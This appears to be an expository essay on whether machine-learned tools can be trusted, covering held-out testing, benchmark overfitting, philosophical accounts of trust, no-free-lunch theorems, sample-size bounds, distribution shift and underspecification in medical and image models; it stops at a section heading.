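# Whether tools that learn from data can be trusted

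## What does it mean to rely on a tool that learned from examples?

A learned model is a computer program whose makers fitted its behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules. Spam filters, programs that look for tumours in medical scans and the language models behind chatbots are all learned models. They do work for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules, and people act on their outputs every day, usually without being able to follow how the program produced them. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have all asked whether people should rely on these outputs, though they have not always meant the same thing by the question.

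A spam filter is the easiest example to start with because it can be very small. A programmer can write one by hand with a single rule that moves a message to the junk folder if the sender is not in the address book and the message contains the word "lottery". This may be a poor rule, since it would junk a message from a relative who writes from a new address about winning the lottery. But anyone who can read the program can work out what it will do with any message, and can find and change the line at fault when it goes wrong.

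A learned spam filter starts from training data, which here means old emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". In a simple version, the program gives every word a number, adds up the numbers for the words in a message, and calls the message spam if the total passes some threshold. The numbers are arbitrary at first. The program works through the emails, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each mistake until it makes few mistakes. Nobody decided how much "lottery" should count, but in a filter this simple a person could still look the number up. A large neural network has billions of such numbers, and they interact in ways that no person can trace from input to output, a condition usually called opacity.

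### Fitting and testing

In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan represent each example as a pair (X, Y), where X is an email and Y is its correct label. The pairs are drawn at random from a distribution P, which describes the whole population of cases and how often each occurs. The learning method searches a collection of candidate functions for an f that assigns labels to emails. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair drawn from P.

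A program that stored every old email with its label would score 100% on those emails but be useless on new ones. The user wants generalisation, which is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. Failure to generalise is a danger in practice. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit its training sample closely and then fail on new samples.

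A filter's accuracy also depends on the mail it receives. If one email in a hundred is spam, a filter that never marks anything as spam is 99% accurate. In a mailbox where half the mail is spam, the same filter is only 50% accurate. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know which distribution it refers to. The usual assumption is that later cases come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calls this assumption strong, but adds that "absent any such assumption, we would be dead in the water".

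To estimate accuracy, the makers use a held-out test. They set some of the labelled emails aside before training, fit the filter on the rest, and count how often it is right on the ones they set aside. Since those emails had no influence on the filter, the success rate on them is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future mail from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows that with N test emails, the chance that the measured rate misses the true accuracy by more than δ is at most 2·exp(−2Nδ²). For 1,000 test emails and a margin of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. The guarantee applies before anyone draws the sample, so an unlucky draw can still give a misleading estimate. Each email kept for the test also leaves one fewer for training.

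None of this holds if the makers also use the test emails to choose the filter. Suppose someone tries a thousand filters on the same hundred emails, and each filter tosses a coin for every message. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the luckiest will probably score about 66. If someone picks that filter for its score and then reports the score, the points above 50 are due to luck. For this reason, Grote and colleagues hold that test data must never help to pick the candidate, which strictly means using a test set only once.

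The harm done by breaking the rule depends on how one breaks it. Public leaderboards, which rank language models by their scores on shared tests, encourage mild breaches. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, calculated how much such a ranking overstates the top model's score, and their corrections ran from about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. Training on the test itself is a much more serious breach. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that versions of T5, an older language model, scored 93.8% and 95.2% on MMLU, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions, after being deliberately overfitted to its test set. The best model on the public leaderboard used for comparison scored 80.9%. The overfitted models had memorised answers, so their scores are no evidence of how they would do on new questions.

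For decades, machine learning researchers have nevertheless broken this rule by reusing test sets, with less harm than theory would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one test set while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt adds that in the image-recognition work of the 2010s, the ranking of models carried over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but their accuracy figures did not. Such rankings help a researcher choose between two methods, but they are much less useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on one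 particular tool, who needs to know how often that tool is wrong. Hardt also notes that people testing models trained on large parts of the internet do not know what those models have already seen, which makes it hard to say whether any test data is unseen.

### What "can it be trusted?" asks

So far the question has been whether the tool is usually right. That depends on the program and the distribution of its inputs, and it can be true or false without anybody knowing. People who ask whether a tool can be trusted often want to know instead whether they are justified in believing the output in front of them, or whether it is right to act on it.

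At least on an ordinary view, whether a user is justified in believing a tool's output depends on the user's evidence. A mail filter downloaded from an unknown website may be right 99 times in 100 while its user has no reason to think so. (Reliabilists in epistemology, who hold that a reliable process justifies a belief whether or not anyone can explain it, would be more inclined to call this user's belief justified.) Conversely, a user may have an excellent test report and still have little reason to believe today's verdict, because today's message is in Finnish and all the test mail was in English.

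Whether to act on a tool's prediction depends partly on how bad each possible mistake would be. In lecture notes from Columbia University, a spam message in the inbox is a mild annoyance, while an important real email in the spam folder is a much worse mistake. Suppose losing a real email does 10 units of harm and letting a spam message through does 1. If p is the probability that a message is spam, junking it has an expected harm of 10(1 − p), and leaving it in the inbox has an expected harm of p. Junking is therefore the better choice only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%, so a user who is 80% sure that a message is spam should leave it in the inbox. If losing a real email were a thousand times as bad as seeing a spam message, a user of the same filter would need to be more than 99.9% sure.

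Someone who acts on a model's output usually has other information too. A doctor who gets a model's reading of a scan has also examined the patient, and has to combine the two. Grote and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy does not show that doctors who use it make more reliable decisions, and that the ideal test would be a randomised trial of doctors' decisions with the tool.

### Trust and reliance

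The word "trust" is also ambiguous. In everyday speech, trusting a tool means relying on it, or acting on its output because of evidence that it is usually right. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly, for dependence on someone who can be held responsible. They often follow Annette Baier, who observed that people can be betrayed when they trust, but only disappointed when they merely rely. For example, a climber has no reason to resent a rope that snaps.

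Koskinen (2023) builds an argument on this distinction in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Large research teams divide their labour, and no member can check everything the others do, often because they lack the expertise. On the view she defends, this dependence is acceptable because colleagues are answerable for their work. Fraud or gross carelessness would be a betrayal, and training, peer review and record-keeping exist partly to discourage and detect it. Relying on instruments also involves trusting people. In Koskinen's example, a person crossing a bridge trusts the engineers and builders. Likewise, a biologist who does not understand a microscope trusts the people who do.

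Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this chain because the chain no longer ends with a person. The computations are too fast and complex for anyone, including the developers, to grasp in full. An image classifier may sort cases in ways that embody value judgements, such as which kind of error is worse, and no one is in a position to take informed responsibility for them. Scientists can only rely on such a tool, and in that respect they rely on it blindly. Her complaint is that the accepted account of how scientists can depend on one another cannot accommodate this reliance. She does not tell scientists to stop using these tools, and she grants that they come to rely on them through testing and validation. She also sees no problem where a model only suggests a hypothesis that people then justify by other means.

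Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that Koskinen's standard for responsibility is too demanding. Parents are responsible for what their three-year-old breaks even though they don't understand how the child's brain works, and researchers are responsible for their conclusions even though they can't fully trace their own thinking. Peters argues that it is enough for developers to be able to design, monitor and control a system so that it works reliably and by accepted procedures. Koskinen answered that a researcher must still be able to give, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications. Peters responds in *Living with Uncertainty* that a radiologist does this by pointing to the plaques on a brain scan and citing her training and past accuracy, and that explanation software can in principle supply similar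 reasons. This argument is weaker than the parental analogy because it depends on software that Peters admits may be only partly faithful to the model.

Another reply starts from the purpose of accountability. Holding colleagues responsible makes them more predictable, including in cases the rules don't cover, and helps people find and correct mistakes. If a tool behaves stably in unusual cases, and people can identify and correct its errors, then perhaps it gives its users what they needed from trust without being a moral agent. This seems right for the spam filter. The user finds the aunt's message in the junk folder and moves it back, the makers refit the filter, and it wouldn't help if the filter could feel guilt. But correction depends on somebody noticing the error in time, and many other uses have nothing like the junk folder to make that easy.

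Someone has to establish that a tool is predictable. *Of opaque oracles*, a paper in the journal Synthese, considers AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The paper argues that relying on an opaque system requires compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the given context, and trustworthy researchers who evaluated it properly, but not trust in the narrow sense. The moral notion of trust seems to apply best to the people who did the testing. Reliance then depends heavily on whether testing can give them the evidence they need.

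### The sceptical argument

A sceptic thinks that it cannot, at least where the stakes are high. The argument runs:

1. Finite data do not settle new cases. Many different rules fit the same pile of emails and disagree about the next one.
2. Testing does not close the gap, because a test is only a further finite set of cases.
3. Opaque models offer no other ground for belief.
4. So high-stakes design choices should stay with people.

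A high-stakes design choice is a hard-to-reverse decision about how to build or release a system, and its errors may take a long time to appear. The argument therefore starts with whether the tool is right, then covers what its users may believe and what they should do.

Duede (2022) supports the middle steps by rejecting three familiar grounds for relying on deep learning models. The first is past performance, either of deep learning in general or of a particular model on data outside its training sample. The other two, as Grote and colleagues summarise them, are that we can treat the model like a scientific instrument or like a human expert, and opacity is an obstacle to both.

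The sceptic can support this conclusion with the example of research on making AI systems safe, some of which AI agents may come to do themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns that many tasks in this research have no clear criteria for success, and that the agents' mistakes may tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Even correct results could together lead to an overconfident judgement that a system is safe. Someone who released the system because of that judgement might not learn of the error until much later.

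The first premise is false if enough data, together with assumptions that people have good reason to accept, can determine the right answer on a new case. The second is false if tests can put a low enough ceiling on the error rate in the cases where people will actually use the tool. The third is false if at least one other source of evidence works, whether that is inspection of the model's internals, its own stated confidence, or an independent check of the answer. The sceptic's conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that people would make these choices better. That premise is false if human judgement, which also rests on finite experience and on processes nobody can fully trace, is wrong as often on the same decisions or does more damage when it is wrong.

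## Can any amount of data guarantee a correct answer on a new case?

The sceptic's first premise, that finite data do not determine the answer in a new case, is much older than machine learning. In 1739–40 David Hume wrote that even when we have often seen two things occur together, "we have no reason to draw any inference" about objects beyond our experience. Poole and Mackworth open the *Limitations* section of their artificial intelligence textbook with this passage.

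Suppose a filter junks messages containing "lottery" because nearly all such messages were spam in the past. Hume's argument implies that neither logic nor experience gives us a reason to expect the next one to be spam. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) divides the argument into these two halves. Logic alone gives no reason because the next lottery message could be a genuine letter without contradiction. Experience gives none because the fact that past patterns have usually continued supports the next prediction only if we already assume that the future will be like the past.

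In 1946 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a further difficulty, which *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) presents in updated form. Call a thing "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so our evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules give different colours for every emerald after 2029. So even someone who is sure that patterns continue still has to decide which pattern to expect.

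Which rule is simplest depends on the features somebody chose to record. "Green" seems simpler than "grue" to us, but not to people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) as their basic colour words. They would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards". *Limitations* has an example closer to computing, with three yes-or-no features x, y and z. Let a be true when an odd number of the three are true, b when exactly one of x and y is, and c when exactly one of y and z is. The new features describe the same eight cases as the old ones. The rule "a" is as short as a rule can be, but it needs a large decision tree in terms of x, y and z. Conversely, the rule "y" becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true" in terms of the new features.

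### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert stated the problem mathematically. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate his result with an example about breakfast. Every morning you get a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty (T) or not (N), and before eating it you predict which, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. A prediction rule needs a forecast for each of seven situations: one before the first day, two before the second (after T or N) and four before the third (after TT, TN, NT or NN). Each forecast can be T or N, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible rules.

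Three of them are listed below, with the number of days each gets wrong. The second and third predict T on the first day because there is no previous day to use.

| History | Always predict T | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

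Every column contains one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. So each rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong on one day in three histories, wrong on two days in another three, and wrong on all three days in one. The same is true of the remaining 125 rules, because for any rule, choosing which days it gets wrong fixes the history. If the rule forecasts T for a day and is wrong, the oatmeal was N that day. There is one way to choose no days, three ways to choose one, three ways to choose two, and one way to choose all three.

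If the eight histories are equally likely, every rule will therefore be wrong half the time on average. Wolpert's theorem extends this to learning methods that sort cases into two classes. Averaged over all the ways inputs could be linked to labels, with equal weight on each, every method has an expected error of 50% on cases outside its training data. Wolpert concluded that all methods are equivalent on average. In his view, there is no more formal justification for cross-validation, which picks the method that did best on examples kept out of training, than for "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that did worst.

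Having seen many other problems first doesn't help either. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. We observe that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and want to know what it returns for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess 0, but the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits just as well and gives 9.

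Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple functions doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a new problem, because each earlier problem is a single example in one larger learning problem, where the same count applies. They make the same point about evolution. Suppose each creature computes some function and dies when that function gives a wrong answer. If the first generation contains every possible function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three tests will do no better than chance on the fourth.

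### What the equal weights assume

Giving every history equal weight means assuming that the past carries no information about the future, so it is not a neutral choice. Suppose the oatmeal was tasty on the first two days. One history continues with T and one with N, so with equal weights the third day is a toss-up. The same would be true after any other start. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, early critics of Wolpert called this the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. Under that assumption, all methods do equally badly.

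Wolpert replied that the burden of proof is on the user of a method, who must show that our world is one of those where the method beats guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald place the same burden on Wolpert. His claim that all methods are equivalent needs the equal weights, and he has justified neither those weights nor the idea that a distribution over possible worlds exists at all. This seems right, though it only removes an argument against learning methods and gives no argument for any of them. *Limitations* argues that since we can in fact learn, the world cannot be random. That is a good reason to believe that the world has been orderly so far, but using it to justify trust in tomorrow's prediction assumes that the order will continue, which is Hume's circle again.

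A weaker theorem holds without any averaging. For every method that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well. No method is good everywhere, so each must have an inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to one rule when several fit the data equally well. The person who predicts "same as yesterday" and the person who predicts the opposite both have one.

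Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that many standard methods leave the user to supply the bias. Such a method takes as input the data and a model of the problem, which here means a stated class of candidate rules. The simplest, empirical risk minimisation, picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the class contains K rules and the n examples are drawn independently from one distribution, whatever it is, the method's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln K / 2n). For a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is 2.6 percentage points. By the same mathematics, the perverse method of picking the rule with the most training mistakes ends up close to the worst rule in the class. Empirical risk minimisation is therefore justified relative to the class in a way the perverse method is not, so the claim that they are equivalent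 fails.

This leaves the choice of class unjustified. If every rule in the class is poor, the method will pick the best of them, which will still be poor. The user may have evidence for the class, but that evidence rests on earlier assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress leads back to Hume's problem of induction. Still, the choice of class is easier to examine in practice than the assumption that "nature is uniform", which nobody knows how to check. An engineer can argue about whether word counts are enough to recognise spam, and can look for cases where they are not.

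### How many examples are enough

For a given class of rules, we can work out how much data a user needs. Suppose a class has a million rules, one of which is always correct, and a rule counts as bad if it is wrong on more than 1% of cases. A bad rule gets a random case right less than 99% of the time, so the chance that it gets 1,850 independent cases right is below 0.99¹⁸⁵⁰, or about 8 in a billion. There are at most a million bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all 1,850 examples is below 1%. Someone who finds a rule that fits them all can therefore be confident that it is at least 99% accurate. A class of a billion rules would need only about 690 more examples.

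Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so we measure how flexible a class is instead of counting its rules. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, give the example of judging mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and a rule is a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. If three mangoes do not lie on one line, straight lines can label them good or bad in all eight possible ways. No arrangement of four mangoes allows all sixteen. The largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way is its VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, so straight lines in a square have a VC dimension of 3. The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a family of sine curves with a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

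The classical sample-size bound, which Aaronson and colleagues take from work by Blumer and others in 1989, requires

m ≥ (C·d/ε) · log(1/(δε)).

The number of training examples is m, d is the VC dimension of the class, and C is a constant the theorem does not specify. The user chooses ε, the highest error rate they will tolerate, and δ, the risk they will accept that the sample is too unrepresentative for the guarantee to hold. If the true rule is in the class and m meets the bound, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases. For straight lines, with ε and δ both at 1%, the bound is about 2,760·C examples. For a class with a VC dimension of 300, it is a hundred times as large.

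In one sense this answers the sceptic's first premise. Data and a well-chosen class can make it very probable that a rule is nearly always right. But no finite m brings ε to zero, and the bound applies only to the average over cases. If half a percent of a user's mail is in Finnish, a filter could misjudge every Finnish message and still be more than 99% accurate. The guarantee is also too weak to be useful when examples are scarce. If a company used its 20 previous releases to learn when to release a product, and chose from a million candidate rules, the margin √(ln K / 2n) would be 59 percentage points.

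The most important condition in practice is that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this a substantial assumption of the "uniformity of nature" kind. It is a statistical version of the link between past and future cases that Hume said was missing, and the training data cannot show that it will hold next year.

### When new cases come from another distribution

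Aaronson and colleagues show how badly learning can fail without that assumption. A network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and in every training photo the top-left pixel happens to be red. Let x1 be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let x2 be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule is x1, but "x1 XOR x2" fits the data equally well, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The two rules give the same answer whenever x2 is 0, so no number of additional photos with a red pixel could distinguish them. If the pixel is yellow, the XOR rule calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

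Nobody seriously expects an image classifier to fail in quite this way, though less artificial failures with the same structure do happen in use. The trouble is that classical theory cannot explain why the silly failure is unlikely. Aaronson and colleagues therefore add an assumption about features. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features in the data. Suppose that the true rule is k-sparse and the learner considers only k-sparse rules. Then the number of examples that suffices is

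m ≥ C · (d + k·log n)/ε · log(1/(δε)),

where d is now the VC dimension of the rules that remain once we have fixed which k features to use. The term k·log n is the price of not knowing which features matter. It is low, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule that fits the training data has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. The same bound holds on any other distribution where the features used by the true rule or the learned rule occur in the same combinations, with the same frequencies, as in training. All other features may change in any way.

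The pixel example shows why the condition has to cover both rules. The true rule uses only x1, and cats and dogs may be as common as before. But the XOR rule also uses x2, which has changed, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it. If the learner considers only rules with one feature, the XOR rule is excluded, and so is "grue", which depends on the date as well as the kind of stone. The rule for "green" uses only the kind of stone, so it doesn't matter that all the dates after 2029 are new.

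A second version of the theorem allows the frequencies to differ somewhat between training and use. If the combinations that matter were at least a tenth as common in training as they are in use, the user needs a little over ten times as many examples. If an important combination never occurred in training, there is no guarantee.

This improves on the classical result because the user can investigate which features a learned rule depends on and whether they have changed. But the condition also involves the features of the true rule, and a user who knew those would have little need to learn it. For a large network, it may be hard to tell even which features the learned rule uses. Goodman's problem also remains, because sparseness depends on the list of features, and people who recorded whether stones were grue would find "grue" sparse. Aaronson and colleagues can allow for rotated coordinates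 by using a few weighted sums of features, but they assume that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as sights and sounds.

### Why large networks generalise anyway

Large neural networks are a problem for the classical theory even when the distribution stays the same. They can have far more adjustable numbers than training examples, and their VC dimension is so large that the sample-size bound is useless. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others that makes it hard to believe that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the class. Standard networks fitted the training images almost perfectly even when the labels were random. With the correct labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones. They did nearly as well when the experimenters switched off the usual safeguards against overfitting.

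None of this refutes the theorem, because these networks do not meet its conditions. A guarantee that covers every distribution requires a small VC dimension, but a method with a large one can still succeed on a particular distribution. We still need to explain why networks that could have fitted pure noise so often find rules that carry over to new cases.

The most popular explanation is a bias towards simplicity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) measures the complexity of a dataset by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nearly all possible datasets have no short program, so they make up most of Wolpert's average, but the real datasets the team examined could be compressed a great deal. Networks also favour simplicity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences with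 short formulas, and even an untrained GPT-2, with its numbers still at random starting values, tended to produce repetitive sequences. The team also turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into small images and gave them to networks designed for photographs, and the networks still generalised well.

This is decent evidence about why networks have succeeded, at least on the kinds of data people have tried. It gives much less reason to rely on one in advance, because the assumption that the next problem will be simple in the relevant sense is itself an induction from earlier problems and may be false. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and others (2025), who found that the usual simplicity bias is not useful everywhere and that common networks suit images better than tables. The airline result does not contradict this, because a network can generalise well on a table without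 the best bias for it.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that no new theory is necessary. He reproduces the puzzling behaviour with a high-degree polynomial, using a penalty that is larger for higher powers of x. The fitted curve is a straight line when the data points lie on one, but it passes through every point even when the data are pure noise. The method has a huge class of rules available and uses the complicated ones only when simpler ones don't fit the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, since it ranks the rules without excluding any. He makes a similar case about "double descent", in which a network's error on new cases falls, rises, then falls again as the network grows. Physicists had described it by 1989, and it also occurs in simple linear models.

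For the mathematics, Wilson turns to a bound that is decades old. Before looking at the data, give every candidate rule h a weight P(h), so that the weights add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on new cases is then at most its error rate on the n training examples plus

√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The weights do not have to reflect the world accurately. Suppose a rule's weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it in some fixed code. With 50,000 examples and δ at 5%, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits gets a margin of about 8 percentage points. One that needs 100,000 bits gets a margin of about 83 points, which is too wide to be useful. Wilson cites a network with millions of adjustable numbers, for which this approach capped the error on a standard set of small images at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

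The same formula helps explain why reusing test sets on Kaggle did so little harm. Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who picks one of 100 million models by its score on 20,000 validation examples. They say that, with 99% probability, the gap between that score and the model's true accuracy is under 3.4 percentage points (the formula they print gives 2.4). This guarantee holds only if the engineer fixed the list of models before seeing the examples.

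The classical theorem connects generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues have found no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single rule, which also varies with the code. Bounds like Wilson's are tight only if the data are structured so that the rules that fit them are short in the chosen code. They argue that calling this "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption look like an established principle. They consider several ways to defend the assumption. The world might be simple, people might collect and organise data so that simple patterns appear in them, or a particular field might have a known structure, as some researchers claim for natural images. The last defence seems the most useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a tool, because it is a definite claim that specialists can test.

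Their objection bears on Wilson's explanation more than on his bound. Nobody can say before training that a network will both fit the data and compress well. But after training, anyone can measure its training error and compressed size, and the guarantee holds however the network reached them. That would justify some reliance on the network before the first new case arrives, as long as the distribution stays the same. A held-out test usually works better, though. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 held-out images give a margin of only 1.2 percentage points at the same 95% confidence, without any compression.

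Ebtekar and colleagues look for a bias that doesn't have to be justified separately for each field. They propose universal induction, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. An ideal learner would average the predictions of all possible computer programs. Each program's starting weight would halve with every extra bit of its length, and weight would shift towards the programs that predicted well. The loss on each prediction is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability given to what actually happened, so a fifty-fifty guess loses one bit and a confident mistake loses many. The learner's total loss will never exceed that of a predictor with starting weight w in the mixture by more than log₂(1/w) bits, however many predictions they make.

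Goodman would ask which programming language to use when measuring a program's length. The 2026 paper answers by letting the programs use all the information the learner already has, including any other languages available to it. A rival can then do much better only if its code contains further information about the data, as if it had seen some of the answers beforehand. This is an elegant reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, but no computer can carry out the procedure, and the paper describes as preliminary the evidence that today's networks approximate it.

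Even a perfect version would not tell a user whether to act on a prediction, because its guarantee only compares it with other predictors, and even the best possible forecaster of a fair coin is right only half the time. The guarantee also applies to the total loss, not to the loss on each prediction. An excess loss of 100 bits is negligible over a million forecasts, but all of it could come from a single forecast in which the learner gave a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to what then happened.

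## What do the training data leave open, and how does it show in use?

The guarantees of learning theory hold only while new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. On other cases, a model can go wrong because the data supported a bad rule, or because several rules fitted the data and the training procedure happened to return a bad one. Either failure can give a patient the same wrong diagnosis, but the difference matters to whoever has to fix the model.

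Surgical ink is an example of misleading data. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious moles with violet ink before removing or photographing them. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a neural network that had European approval as a medical device for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the pictures. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles when they were unmarked, 58 when they were marked, and 3 after the ink was cropped out. The team suggests that ink may have been especially common in the melanoma pictures among the network's roughly 120,000 training images.

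If so, the network learned its data well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) points out that the doctor who drew the mark may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate rule for such photographs has to use the ink. The rule fails when doctors use the network to help decide which moles are suspicious, because nobody has marked any yet.

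Suppose a hospital has 100 photographs, half of them of melanomas and half of harmless moles. Ink appears beside 45 of the melanomas and 5 of the moles, so the rule "ink means cancer" gets 90 photographs right. The rule "an irregular outline means cancer" gets 80 right. The ink rule will also score higher on a held-out test of similar photographs. Cropping out all the ink solves the problem, because the outline rule then scores higher.

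Suppose that in another hospital's photographs, which contain no ink, every melanoma has both an irregular outline and uneven colour, and every harmless mole has neither. A rule based on either feature alone would classify every photograph correctly, but the two rules would give different answers for a mole with an irregular outline and even colour. These photographs don't show which rule to use, much as those with a red corner pixel didn't show whether to use the sensible rule or the XOR rule. Cleaning can't help because no photograph contains anything misleading. The hospital could remove the colour from its pictures, but it would need knowledge from outside them to know that colour is the feature to remove. Otherwise it has to find moles with only one of the two features.

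Silent data can defeat even a model of exactly the right form. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic in which the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D.

N is the population, S the number of people still susceptible, β the transmission rate, and D the average number of days a patient stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β or D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. The early case counts look the same, but infections peak at about 30% of the population when D is 10 and at under 5% when D is 2. In the simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

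### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues call this condition underspecification. A model's loss is a number measuring how bad each prediction is. A training procedure is underspecified if, with the same data and type of model, it could return many different models whose expected loss on the training distribution is about equally close to the best possible. This is harmless if the models behave alike wherever people use them, but it causes trouble when different inductive biases lead them to give different answers on other distributions. A held-out test cannot tell these models apart, so which one the makers get depends on their arbitrary choices.

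If misleading data were the only cause of failures in use, two networks that learned from the same data by the same method should fail in the same way. To test this, the team trained networks repeatedly and changed only the random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting values and the order of its examples. They then gave the networks stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

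In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They also fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The stress tests included ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

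| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. Even on ObjectNet, where the copies had similar accuracies, two copies gave different answers for 51% of the photographs on average, compared with 16% on ordinary ImageNet.

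Their medical case was a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. Such a network could be most useful in places with few doctors, where it would have to work with many types of camera. The team fine-tuned it ten times on images from the United States and India, changing only the random starting values for this last stage of training. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. The scores varied more on 287 images from a camera type that was absent from training than on 3,712 ordinary test images. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 7 times in 1,000. Two of the networks gave almost equally accurate risk estimates for each of the four familiar camera types, but their accuracy clearly differed for the fifth.

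Ten networks and one new camera provide little evidence about how large such differences usually are. But a clinic should still worry, because it would get only one of the ten networks, and the ordinary test would not show which one it had.

Linear models have this problem too, not just neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic data, mostly from British people. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can replace another as a predictor, so each model used a different selection. The models performed about equally well on new British people, but their performance varied much more on people the study classed as "non-British". The correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

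### The pretraining lottery

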